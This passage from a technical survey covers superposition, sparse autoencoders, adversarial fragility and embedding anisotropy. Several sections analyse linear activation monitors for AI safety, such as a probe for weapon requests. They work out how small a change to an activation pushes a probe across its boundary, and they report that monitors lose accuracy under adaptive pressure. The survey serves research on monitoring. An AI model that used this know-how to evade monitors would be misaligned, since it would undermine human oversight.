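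Real activations also contain parts that no list of features accounts for, which Vompa treats as noise. The noise and the interference together must stay within the permitted error. Reserving half of that error for noise quadruples the sufficient dimension, to about 31,000 in the example.

### Correlated features

Neither bound accounts for features that tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied how a network arranges features whose correlations come from real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, and trained small networks to compress this list into at least a few hundred dimensions and then reconstruct it. Each word is a feature, so the researchers knew every feature and its representation vector.

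The networks arranged the vectors for many words so that their overlaps were helpful. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, and their vectors overlap positively, so the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". The month vectors form a circle in which neighbouring months overlap, and if all twelve months appear, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. Although none of the month vectors is perpendicular to all the others, a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in which months were present.

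The network needed context to reconstruct rarer words. It could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but in real passages its reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variance. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained the word. When the same context appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and a ReLU suppressed most of the false reading.

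Correlated features make a probe more accurate on ordinary text but less reliable on unusual text. Suppose a probe for Christmas adds 0.4 for the word "Christmas" and 0.2 each for "December" and "snow", and detects Christmas when the total exceeds 0.5. A typical Christmas passage with all three words scores 0.8, and a passage about a snowy December without Christmas scores 0.4, so the probe classifies both correctly. But a passage about Christmas in July also scores 0.4, so the probe misses it.

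Correlation does not make all features linearly accessible. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that the 522 most frequent words were linearly recoverable, using a cut-off of 0.5 for successful reconstruction, while 4,073 others required a nonlinear decoder. Helpful overlap was most prominent in networks with few dimensions or when training penalized large weights, because correlated words can be represented with shorter vectors if they share directions. Language models are also trained with such penalties, and researchers have found similar circular arrangements of months in them. But these small networks only reconstruct their input, while language models also use their features for other purposes.

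### A monitor needs only one feature

The k² bound applies when linear probes must read all m features. A monitor for weapon requests only has to read one, or perhaps a few dozen if its developers divide the topic into parts. Reading a single feature on a given input doesn't require a union bound over the features, so Vompa's formula gives about 2,120 dimensions in the example instead of 7,600.

A single feature can also be exempt from the lower bound. If the model reserves a dimension for it, so that every other representation vector is perpendicular to its own, a linear probe can read it without interference on every input. Shi and colleagues describe a simplified model, due to Adam Scherlis and others, in which training gives the most important features their own dimensions, drops the least important, and makes the rest share dimensions. Importance in that model means effect on the training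 loss, so a feature that matters greatly to a safety team may matter little for predicting text and then have to share a dimension.

A fitted probe can also avoid interference that the model did not avoid. With d = 4,096, a developer who knew the representation vectors could choose a probe vector exactly perpendicular to those of 2,048 other features. If the vectors are random, this makes the probe vector about 1.4 times as long and increases interference from the remaining features by the same factor. This is worthwhile when most of the features that appear alongside the target are among those 2,048. Logistic regression does something similar without knowing the vectors, for features that vary in the training data, because interference from them makes the fit worse.

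These calculations give no reason to expect superposition to prevent a single linear monitor from detecting its target feature accurately on ordinary inputs at current model widths. Accuracy could suffer if many more features are active than in the example, or if the target is weak. If the target shares its directions with other features, some unusual combination of active features may still push the monitor's reading across the threshold.

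### Sparse autoencoders

Developers sometimes want to read many features without labelling examples of each. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to find them in unlabelled activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of numbers, usually much longer than d, of which only a few are nonzero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned vector and adds the results. Training adjusts both parts so that the sum is close to x. Researchers hope that each learned vector, or dictionary entry, matches the representation vector of one feature.

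A standard SAE encoder computes each number in a single pass, as ReLU(w·x + b). This is a linear probe with a threshold, so the argument about biases and ReLUs applies. An SAE of this type cannot detect features on every k-sparse input unless linear probes can. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest dot products, so its threshold changes from one input to the next. The theorem of Garg and colleagues does not strictly cover TopK, but Vompa places it in the same regime because its encoder also computes each dot product once, without correcting for interference.

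Correcting for overlap between features takes more than one pass. Suppose two features are represented by unit vectors with a cosine of 0.6, and only the first is active, with strength 1. Probes that use the same vectors give readings of 1 and 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 produces a false alarm for the second feature. Matching pursuit finds the feature with the largest reading, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and repeats the process on what is left. In this example, the first subtraction leaves nothing, so the second feature's reading falls to 0.

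Researchers call an SAE's encoder amortised because it replaces this separate calculation for each input with one learned function. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the encoder finds the best sparse code for every activation only if it is flexible enough and trained well enough. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinear step must fail in some cases that compressed sensing can solve.

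Language models might not share this limit. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture of current language models, can perform iterative decoding over several layers. A model could therefore use features packed too densely for any linear probe to read. Whether trained models do this is unknown.

Vompa tested iterative encoders on Qwen3-4B by replacing activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring the increase in the model's text-prediction loss. The increase was 0.100 with a one-pass TopK encoder and 0.041 with 32 steps of matching pursuit. A different iterative method, which adjusts all the active features together, gave 0.098 after four steps and 0.132 after sixteen, so extra steps don't guarantee improvement. The test measures how well the whole activation is preserved, so a monitor could still miss the one feature it needs even when the reconstruction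 is good.

A larger obstacle is that the dictionary may be wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated artificial activations from known features and withheld certain combinations of features from training. The task was to tell whether one feature was stronger than 0.5. On the withheld combinations, an iterative method given the true representation vectors was about 97% accurate, with up to 10,000 features. With at most 500 features, the same method with a learned dictionary reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more features, it no longer learned the right vectors and did worse than the probe. Giving an SAE an iterative encoder while keeping its learned dictionary hardly helped.

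The differences nearly disappeared on real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on eight text classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story. Mean accuracy was 95.8% with the iterative method, 95.6% with a linear probe on the raw activations and 94.6% with a TopK SAE. Interference evidently did little harm to the linear probes on these tasks. However, the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts. The artificial experiment found the largest gap on combinations of concepts withheld from training, and no public natural-language benchmark withholds known combinations in this way.

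Learning the right dictionary from activations alone is difficult because many different sets of vectors can produce the same sums. Sparsity rules out some of these sets, and access to the rest of the network could rule out more. In *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, Liu (2025) considers a function that adds up one response for each feature, where each response depends only on the input's dot product with that feature's vector. An algorithm that can choose inputs and observe the function's output can find the vectors efficiently, even if they outnumber the dimensions, as long as the responses are nonlinear and no two vectors are almost parallel. If the responses are linear, they merge into a single dot product and no algorithm can separate them. A researcher could feed chosen activations into the later layers of a language model, but the guarantee holds only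 if those layers approximate a sum of separate responses. This is a strong assumption because the layers combine features with one another.

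## Worst-case inputs and small perturbations

Someone who can choose the combination of active features can make a probe fail even if the probe reads almost every ordinary input correctly. How much they must change an ordinary input depends on where the probe's errors lie. Researchers have mostly studied this with image classifiers, which often mislabel adversarial examples, images changed so slightly that people hardly notice.

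### The distance to a probe's boundary

A linear probe with probe vector w and threshold b raises an alarm when w·x exceeds b. Adding a vector p to the activation changes the score by w·p. This is at most |w||p|, and it reaches that size only if p is parallel to w. The shortest change that brings x to the boundary therefore has length

|w·x − b| / |w|.

Suppose the activations in two classes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 directions, and the origin lies midway between the class means. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.99, the class means are 3.29 apart along w by the earlier AUROC formula. With a threshold halfway between them, a typical activation lies about 1.6 from the boundary. Its length is about √4,096 = 64, so moving it by 2.6% of its length is enough to reach the boundary.

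The activation's length is so much greater than the distance because it combines the variation in all 4,096 directions, while the score depends on only one. If the separation along w stays the same, the ratio of length to distance grows like √d. A change in a random direction typically shifts the score by only 1/64 of its length, so it would have to be about 105 units long, longer than the activation, to have the same effect as the change along w.

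If w's coordinates are equal in size, the shortest change alters each coordinate by only 0.026. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) gives the general formula. When distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, it equals |w·x − b| divided by the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates.

### The isoperimetric argument

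A curved boundary doesn't help in the Gaussian case. Isoperimetric inequalities limit how slowly a set can grow when we add every point within a distance ε of it. For a standard Gaussian, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains, the slowest-growing sets are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a hyperplane. If a set has probability q, the points within ε of it have a total probability of at least

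Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A linear probe's alarm region is a half-space. Among all monitors that flag the same share of Gaussian activations, it therefore has the fewest activations within any given distance of its alarm region.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied the same idea to a sphere. Their argument needs four premises:

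1. The inputs are spread uniformly over the sphere.
2. The classifier mislabels some share of them greater than zero.
3. An input can move in any direction along the sphere.
4. A small move does not change the correct label.

On a unit sphere in 4,096 dimensions, an error region that holds one millionth of the points is farthest from the other points, on average, when it is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond some hyperplane. The coordinate perpendicular to that hyperplane nearly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/64. It exceeds 4.75 standard deviations for about one point in a million, so the cap starts where the coordinate is 4.75/64, or about 0.074. The half of the points with a positive coordinate in this direction therefore all lie within about 0.074 of the cap. If an error region of the same size has any other shape, at least half of the points still lie within that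 distance of it.

Two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart, so 0.074 is a short distance. It grows slowly as the classifier becomes more accurate, reaching only 0.11 at an error rate of one in a trillion. For half of the points to be at least 0.5 from the nearest error, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

An error rate of one in a million is a strong average-case guarantee, but it rules out a uniform guarantee over the whole sphere. In this setting, it also rules out the much weaker guarantee that the classifier is right everywhere within 0.074 of most inputs. Random noise would rarely reveal the nearby errors, because a random step of that length hardly moves a point towards the cap.

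Gilmer and colleagues tested this by training networks to distinguish a sphere of radius 1 from one of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions. They trained one network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. A search along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Across three quite different architectures, the average distance to an error was close to the maximum the theorem permits for networks with measurable error rates.

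Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a related result that doesn't require any errors. If a classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to a class, then a random point of that class is either misclassified or within ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

1 − V√(π/8) exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

Here V is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution on the sphere. For V = 1, d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, fewer than one point in a billion escapes.

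### Classifiers without errors

The two spheres can be classified perfectly, and Gilmer and colleagues' argument does not apply to a perfect classifier. They trained on 50 million points a network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, and it classified every point on both spheres correctly. The same kind of network trained on one million points made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that gives a nearly perfect and robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

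Shafahi and colleagues' theorem counts every nearby change of label, including correct ones. If two classes fill the two halves of a high-dimensional sphere, most points lie near the border between them, and a classifier that changes its answer at that border is correct. The theorem therefore shows fragility only if the correct label stays the same over the distance ε.

### Data that do not fill the sphere

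Restricting a class to part of the sphere weakens the theorem, but perhaps less than expected. In 4,096 dimensions, the points whose cosine with a fixed direction exceeds 0.1 make up less than a ten-billionth of the sphere. For a class spread evenly over that region, V exceeds ten billion and the bound is vacuous at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.15 it again covers nearly every point. If the class is confined to a surface with fewer dimensions, V is infinite and the bound is vacuous for every ε.

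Unequal variances also weaken the argument. Prescott and colleagues extend the Gaussian inequality to this case, and the distance of 4.75 becomes 4.75 times the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variance. If that direction carries a share s of the total variance, the distance is 4.75√s times the typical length of a vector measured from the mean. With 4,096 directions of equal variance, the distance is 0.074 times the typical length, as before. But if one direction carries 10% of the variance, the distance is 1.5 times the typical length, so the inequality no longer guarantees that errors are close to ordinary inputs. They may still be close if the classifier separates inputs along a direction with little variance.

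Gilmer and colleagues found two half-spaces at very different distances from the images in MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. One, along the direction of greatest variance, held 1% of the images and was 6.59 away from the images on average. The other, along a direction with little variance, held only 0.01% of them but was 0.084 away on average. For a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3. Errors on this data can therefore lie much farther away than the network's errors did.

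In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this comparison into a general measurement. They searched for a region that contains at least a chosen share of the images, with as few other images as possible that a small change could move into it. Any such region describes a possible classifier that is wrong inside the region and right elsewhere. They compared the result with a network that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples to make it robust. Prescott and colleagues later repeated the search with half-spaces instead of combinations of boxes.

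| Images and largest change per pixel | Error region | Share of images inside | Share inside or within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Mahloujifar and colleagues | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Prescott and colleagues | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mahloujifar and colleagues | 14.22% | 29.21% |
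| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mahloujifar and colleagues | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Prescott and colleagues | 5.22% | 6.28% |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, concentration could explain at most about half of the network's fragility in the 2019 measurement. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that it was not the only cause. On MNIST, the trained network seemed close to the limit in that measurement, but the later search over half-spaces showed that it was not. Prescott and colleagues went further and ruled out concentration as the explanation for these image sets. Both searches covered only regions of certain shapes, so an even better region may exist, which would strengthen their conclusion.

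Neither result shows that anyone can train such a classifier. The hypothetical classifiers label every point outside the chosen region correctly, and a learning algorithm may be unable to find them. The measurements were also made on images, not language-model activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, is similarly cautious about the sphere argument, judging that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

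### The effect of image size

Adding dimensions does not necessarily make classifiers easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles every distance between images, and it also doubles the change needed to fool every possible classifier, so that change stays the same relative to the size of the images. But ordinary networks became easier to fool on the larger images, while networks trained on adversarial examples followed the predicted scaling. CIFAR-10 images were much easier to attack than enlarged MNIST images with about the same number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images.

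Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested more realistic changes of size. They reduced photographs and AI-generated pictures to four sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels and trained 192 networks, some with defences. They checked the theorems' premise by estimating the volume of the smallest box around each class, aligned with its principal components. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the dimension grew, and when they put these volumes into Shafahi and colleagues' formula, the lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was below zero. The volume estimates may be too small, because most of the images were altered copies of a much smaller set of originals, but the classes were clearly far from filling the space.

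Larger images were still easier to attack. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of images fell about sixfold on food photographs and more than twentyfold on AI-generated pictures, while the number of pixels rose 39-fold. If classes filled the space evenly, the total length of the change would stay constant, so the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. If enlarging an image only duplicated pixels, the mean squared change would not fall. The results lie between these two cases, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this is due to the data or the networks.

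### Which changes are possible

An attacker may be able to move an activation only in some directions. The distance to a linear probe's boundary is then |w·x − b| divided by the length of w's projection onto the span of those directions. For 100 random directions out of 4,096, the projection is about 0.16 times as long as w, so the distance in the example with an AUROC of 0.99 rises from 1.6 to about 10.5, or 16% of the activation's length. This probably overstates the protection, because a probe works only if different texts have different scores along w, so w is not random relative to the changes that text can produce.

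Text also restricts how far an activation can move in one step. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, replacing one token of a 500-token prompt gives about 64 million alternatives. These produce a finite set of scattered activations, whereas in the isoperimetric argument, an input can move to any point in its neighbourhood. David and colleagues measured average rotations of 43° to 56° for typing errors. On a unit sphere, these are distances of 0.73 to 0.94, roughly 10 to 13 times the 0.074 in the example. An error region within 0.074 of an activation might therefore contain no activation that any prompt produces.

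However, restricting text to discrete tokens gives no guarantee either. Two texts with the same meaning can have activations that are far apart, so a proof that covers every small change to an activation would miss many equivalent texts. In practice, activation monitors have become less accurate under adaptive pressure. A probe can fail on new text simply because its direction was wrong, so the isoperimetric argument is not needed to explain this loss of accuracy.

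### Superposition as a cause of fragility

Interference offers a different explanation. Suppose someone changes the values of many features slightly, and let ρ be the length of the vector that lists these changes. To find how far the reading of a probe with direction w shifts, multiply each change by the dot product of w with the changed feature's representation vector, then add the results. The shift is at most ρ times the square root of the sum of the squared dot products. If w and the representation vectors are random unit vectors in d dimensions, each squared dot product averages 1/d. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the sum is about 244 and its square root is about 15.6. Tiny changes to many other features can therefore move the reading about 16 times as far as a change of the same length to the probe's target feature alone.

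This affects how much the features, and therefore the input, must change to move an activation to the probe's boundary, but the activation's distance from the boundary is still |w·x − b|/|w|. The explanation doesn't require the data to fill a sphere.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They increased superposition in some networks by making the features rarer. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more fragile, although fragility dropped temporarily when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training on adversarial examples reduced both fragility and superposition. In one comparison, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. Adversarially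 trained networks were often less fragile than their superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the vectors seems to matter too.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because nobody knows its features. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of it that differed in robustness and found that the activations of the more robust versions were easier to reconstruct. They interpret this as less superposition, but the experiment does not rule out that those activations were easier to reconstruct because they vary in fewer directions. In the last group of layers, adversarial images activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as normal images, as the interference explanation predicts. Gorton and Lewis could not change the superposition in ResNet18 directly, so they could not test whether it makes the network fragile.

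Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct class is the one with the most evidence, so they could calculate the correct label after any change to the input. When a network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, the attacks that a standard search found had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with the best attack calculated from the class vectors. The network was linear, so a search that follows its gradient should find roughly this direction. A stronger result is that when the network had one dimension per class, it represented the classes along perpendicular directions and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

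The experiments also suggest why an attack on one network often works on another. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their class vectors differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were strongly correlated, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

In image classifiers, the effect depended heavily on width. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final classification. They then used the overlaps between class vectors to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The network with the two-dimensional layer was also less accurate, at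 59% compared with 89%. Without a narrow layer, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

The weak correlation with ten dimensions comes from attacks that succeeded. The class vectors in that network had an average absolute cosine of only 0.12, so an image classifier, unlike the network in the artificial task, can be fragile with little interference in its last layer. Interference in earlier layers may have contributed, but the main experiments did not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause fragility but do not claim it is necessary.

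## Anisotropy and the choice of distance

Language model activations vary mostly along a few directions, as do those of Stevinson and colleagues' image classifier after strong weight decay. Many language model activations also share a large common component. Because of this anisotropy, the activations of unrelated texts can have a cosine similarity far from zero, so a cosine similarity means little until we know how the model's activations are spread.

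*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen words. If all directions were equally common, this average would be 0.

### Two sources of anisotropy

The first source is a shared mean. We can write an activation as x = μ + z, where μ is the mean over all inputs and z is the deviation from it. For two unrelated inputs, the average dot product is |μ|², because the terms that contain a deviation average to zero. The average squared length is |μ|² + T, where T is the total variance, summed over all directions. If most activations have similar lengths, the average cosine is therefore about

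|μ|² / (|μ|² + T).

The formula for the average cosine does not include the number of dimensions. The average is 0.5 if the mean is as long as a typical deviation, √T, and 0.9 if it is three times as long.

The second source is unequal variance. Suppose the mean is zero and the variances along the principal components are λ₁, …, λ_d. The average dot product of two unrelated activations x and y is then 0. Along component i, the product xᵢyᵢ has variance λᵢ². The products for different components are uncorrelated, so the whole dot product has variance Σλᵢ². Each activation has a squared length of about Σλᵢ, so the variance of the cosine is about

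Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)².

This is 1 divided by the effective dimension. The average cosine stays at zero, but the typical size of a cosine grows from 1/√d to 1 over the square root of the effective dimension. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) points out that we can also use this relation in reverse, to estimate an effective dimension from how much the cosines of centred embeddings vary.

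The cosines follow a bell curve only if no single coordinate dominates the dot product, a condition that *Axis Tour* (2024) states in its derivation. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, the cosines cluster near 1 and −1.

Papers also measure effective dimension in different ways. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) uses a formula based on the entropy of the variances, which gives 1.38 for two directions with variances 1.8 and 0.2, while the formula used here gives 1.22. Neither measure determines the shape of the distribution, and estimates of both depend on the sample size. For example, 1,000 samples from a Gaussian with equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions appear to have an effective dimension of only about 800.

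### The cosine of 0.1 again

If directions are uniformly random, the cosine of 0.1 between "deception" and "refusal" in the earlier example is 6.4 standard deviations from zero. But if the effective dimension is 50, the cosines between unrelated directions have a standard deviation of 1/√50, or about 0.14. A cosine of 0.1 is then 0.7 standard deviations from zero, and nearly half of unrelated pairs would have a cosine at least that large in absolute value.

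This calculation assumes that the researcher found each direction by subtracting the average activation of one group of texts from that of another. The shared mean cancels. If the groups are arbitrary, the remaining difference varies along the same directions as the activations do, which gives the baseline of 0.14. Logistic regression weights the directions differently, so its baseline can differ. In either case, the researcher can measure the baseline by repeatedly shuffling the labels and extracting new directions, then computing the cosines between them.

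*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) still uses the uniform baseline. It treats a cosine similarity of 0.108, three standard deviations for uniformly random directions in 768 dimensions, as a threshold for significance in embedding spaces. BERT-base, a language model from 2018, also has 768 coordinates, but the measurements in Parupudi's *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) imply an effective dimension of about 50. At that dimension, about 45% of unrelated pairs would exceed the threshold even after we subtract the mean.

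### Measurements on trained models

Ethayarajh studied three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. If random words in a layer average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than an average pair of random words, even though 0.95 would normally suggest almost identical representations. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's average for random words from the raw similarities.

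In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced much of this anisotropy to a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution. In two layers of the model XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for at least 99% of the average cosine.

A coordinate with a large constant value raises all cosines by about the same amount and hardly affects which pairs are most similar, but one with a large variance can determine the whole similarity ranking. To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant coordinate and recalculated the cosines. The new cosines explained only 5% of the variation in the old ones in BERT's layer 11, and only 3% in XLNet's last layer, so one coordinate had largely determined which pairs looked similar. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the last layers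 of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. Dominant coordinates often responded to full stops or to a token's position at the start of the text.

More recent models vary widely. The table uses Parupudi's measurements of sentence embeddings. The effective dimensions are approximate because the paper gives them as rounded fractions of d.

| Model | Coordinates | Average cosine | Effective dimension | Typical cosine after subtracting the mean |
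|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.996 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.57 | 7 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.47 | 16 | 0.25 |
| BERT-base | 768 | 0.55 | 50 | 0.14 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 0.70 | 120 | 0.09 |
| all-mpnet-base | 768 | 0.02 | 170 | 0.08 |

The last two models are embedders, which are trained specifically to compare texts. E5-large has a higher average cosine than Qwen2.5-7B but an effective dimension about 17 times as large, so average cosine alone is not enough to tell how many directions a model uses. The assumed effective dimension of 50 is not extreme, since both 7-billion-parameter models in the table fall well below it.

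In *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval*, Loghmani (2026) puts the average similarity of unrelated texts at 0.3 to 0.7 for many encoders, and argues that a threshold must be well above the encoder's average. A threshold of 0.6 would be strict for all-mpnet-base but would flag most unrelated pairs with E5-large.

*Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba-130M, a small language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. The final states for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999. When Wagh and Singh instead averaged the model's outputs over all tokens, the average cosine for the same sentences was 0.453. They conclude that the anisotropy belongs to the raw state and not to the model as a whole. But on 1,500 sentence pairs from a similarity benchmark, the averaged outputs had a mean cosine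 of 0.9966, so the contrast may not extend beyond those ten sentences.

Speech models are anisotropic too. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, report an anisotropy of 0.46 for XLSR-53, a model trained on recordings in 53 languages. Their formula averages 1 minus the cosine, but they interpret higher values as more anisotropic, so the average cosine is 0.54 if they used the formula as written, or 0.46 if they averaged the cosine itself.

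*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) measured input embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first layer, in some of the largest open models. The average cosine was 0.01 for DeepSeek-V3-Base, 0.02 for Qwen3-32B, 0.05 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.45 for the much smaller SmolLM2-135M. Because the mean vector of GPT-OSS-120B has a length of 22, Shravan calls it about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model, excluding SmolLM2. But that length depends on the scale of the embeddings. An average cosine of 0.05 implies that the embeddings are about 100 long, so the shared mean is a small part of them. These figures cannot be compared directly with those in the table, since anisotropy usually increases in later layers.

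### Disputed causes

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan et al., 2026) reviews several explanations for anisotropy. Some researchers attribute it to the training objective, especially in models that use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. Others attribute it to uneven token frequency, because the updates for rare tokens can push many embeddings in a common direction. A third group argues that self-attention produces anisotropy whatever the objective.

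None of these explanations covers every measured case. Mamba and ELMo are anisotropic without self-attention, and XLSR-53 is anisotropic without a text vocabulary. all-mpnet-base does use self-attention, but its average cosine is only 0.02. It was trained to give different sentences different directions, so the objective evidently matters. But E5-large was also trained for similarity, and its average cosine is 0.70.

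In a regression on 2,710 pairs of uses of the same word with the same meaning, *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that the cosine fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled. At that rate, the cosine would be about 0.1 lower for a word 1,000 times as common as another.

Bernas and colleagues propose that anisotropy comes from the structure of language combined with token frequency. They assume that the representations near any token lie close to a curved surface with few dimensions. Frequent tokens stay close to a central point, and the surface is almost flat over short enough distances. If a representation moves a short distance t along the surface, the surface bends away from its flat approximation by only about t². The training updates are therefore much larger along the surface than perpendicular to it, and later updates amplify the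 difference.

Their evidence for the first step is mixed. During training, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less than those of rare tokens in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log-frequency and distance from the centre. In the two EuroBERT models, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1.

For the second step, they found the main directions of variation in the early activations of ten models, and compared the training gradient along these directions with the gradient along an equal number of perpendicular ones. Early in training, the squared gradient per dimension was often at least ten times as large along the main directions, though the difference usually shrank later. At the input to EuroBERT-610m's last layer, for example, the ratio fell from 20.6 to 1.6. This agrees with the theory but only weakly favors it over the alternatives. The gradient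 of a layer's weights is a sum of activations multiplied by error signals, so it tends to be largest along the directions in which the activations vary most, whatever caused the uneven variation.

### Defect or useful compression

Researchers first treated anisotropy as a defect because it makes unrelated texts look similar. Bernas and colleagues suggest that it may also be a useful form of compression, which lets a model with many parameters generalize as if it had fewer. They cite work showing that perfectly isotropic representations can conflict with clustering and linear classification. For example, two tight, well-separated clusters put most of the variance along the line between them, so a feature that is very easy for a probe to read can make the activations more anisotropic.

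Cosine comparisons can still work when the average cosine is high, as they did with the speech model XLSR-53. Rosina Fernandez and colleagues used the model, without further training, to search 1,000 recorded sentences by cosine for a spoken word that occurred in ten of them. At the best layer, 69% of the top five results contained the word, compared with 28% for a standard set of acoustic features. Both figures include the recording the query came from, which is always an easy match.

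To test when anisotropy harms cosine similarity, Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders and seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs, scoring each measure by its rank correlation with the labels. One alternative to cosine replaces every coordinate with its rank within its own vector and then correlates the ranks. The largest coordinate then gets the same rank whether it is 1,000 or barely above the second largest.

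In the ten encoders where no coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the variance, the best alternative improved on cosine by only 0.001 on average. In the other nine, cosine's average correlation was 0.324, and the rank-based measure alone added 0.053. The gain was largest for GPT-2, where one coordinate accounted for 41% of the variance.

The harm comes mainly from unequal variance rather than the shared mean. E5-large has an average cosine of 0.70, yet no alternative noticeably outperformed cosine on it. Across all encoders, the gain over cosine correlated at 0.95 with the share of variance in the largest coordinate (0.91 without GPT-2), but at only 0.69 with the average cosine. A shared mean adds roughly the same amount to all cosines, which leaves most of the ranking intact but shifts the threshold at which a filter should raise an alarm.

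Training did not fully determine which group an encoder belonged to. E5-Mistral, an embedder trained with a cosine objective, was in the group where alternatives helped, and multilingual BERT, an ordinary language model, was in the group where they didn't. The rank-based measure did not make up for a poor encoder. Cosine's average correlation was 0.602 in the ten encoders with well-spread variance, far above the average for any measure in the other nine.

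### Cosines that depend on arbitrary choices

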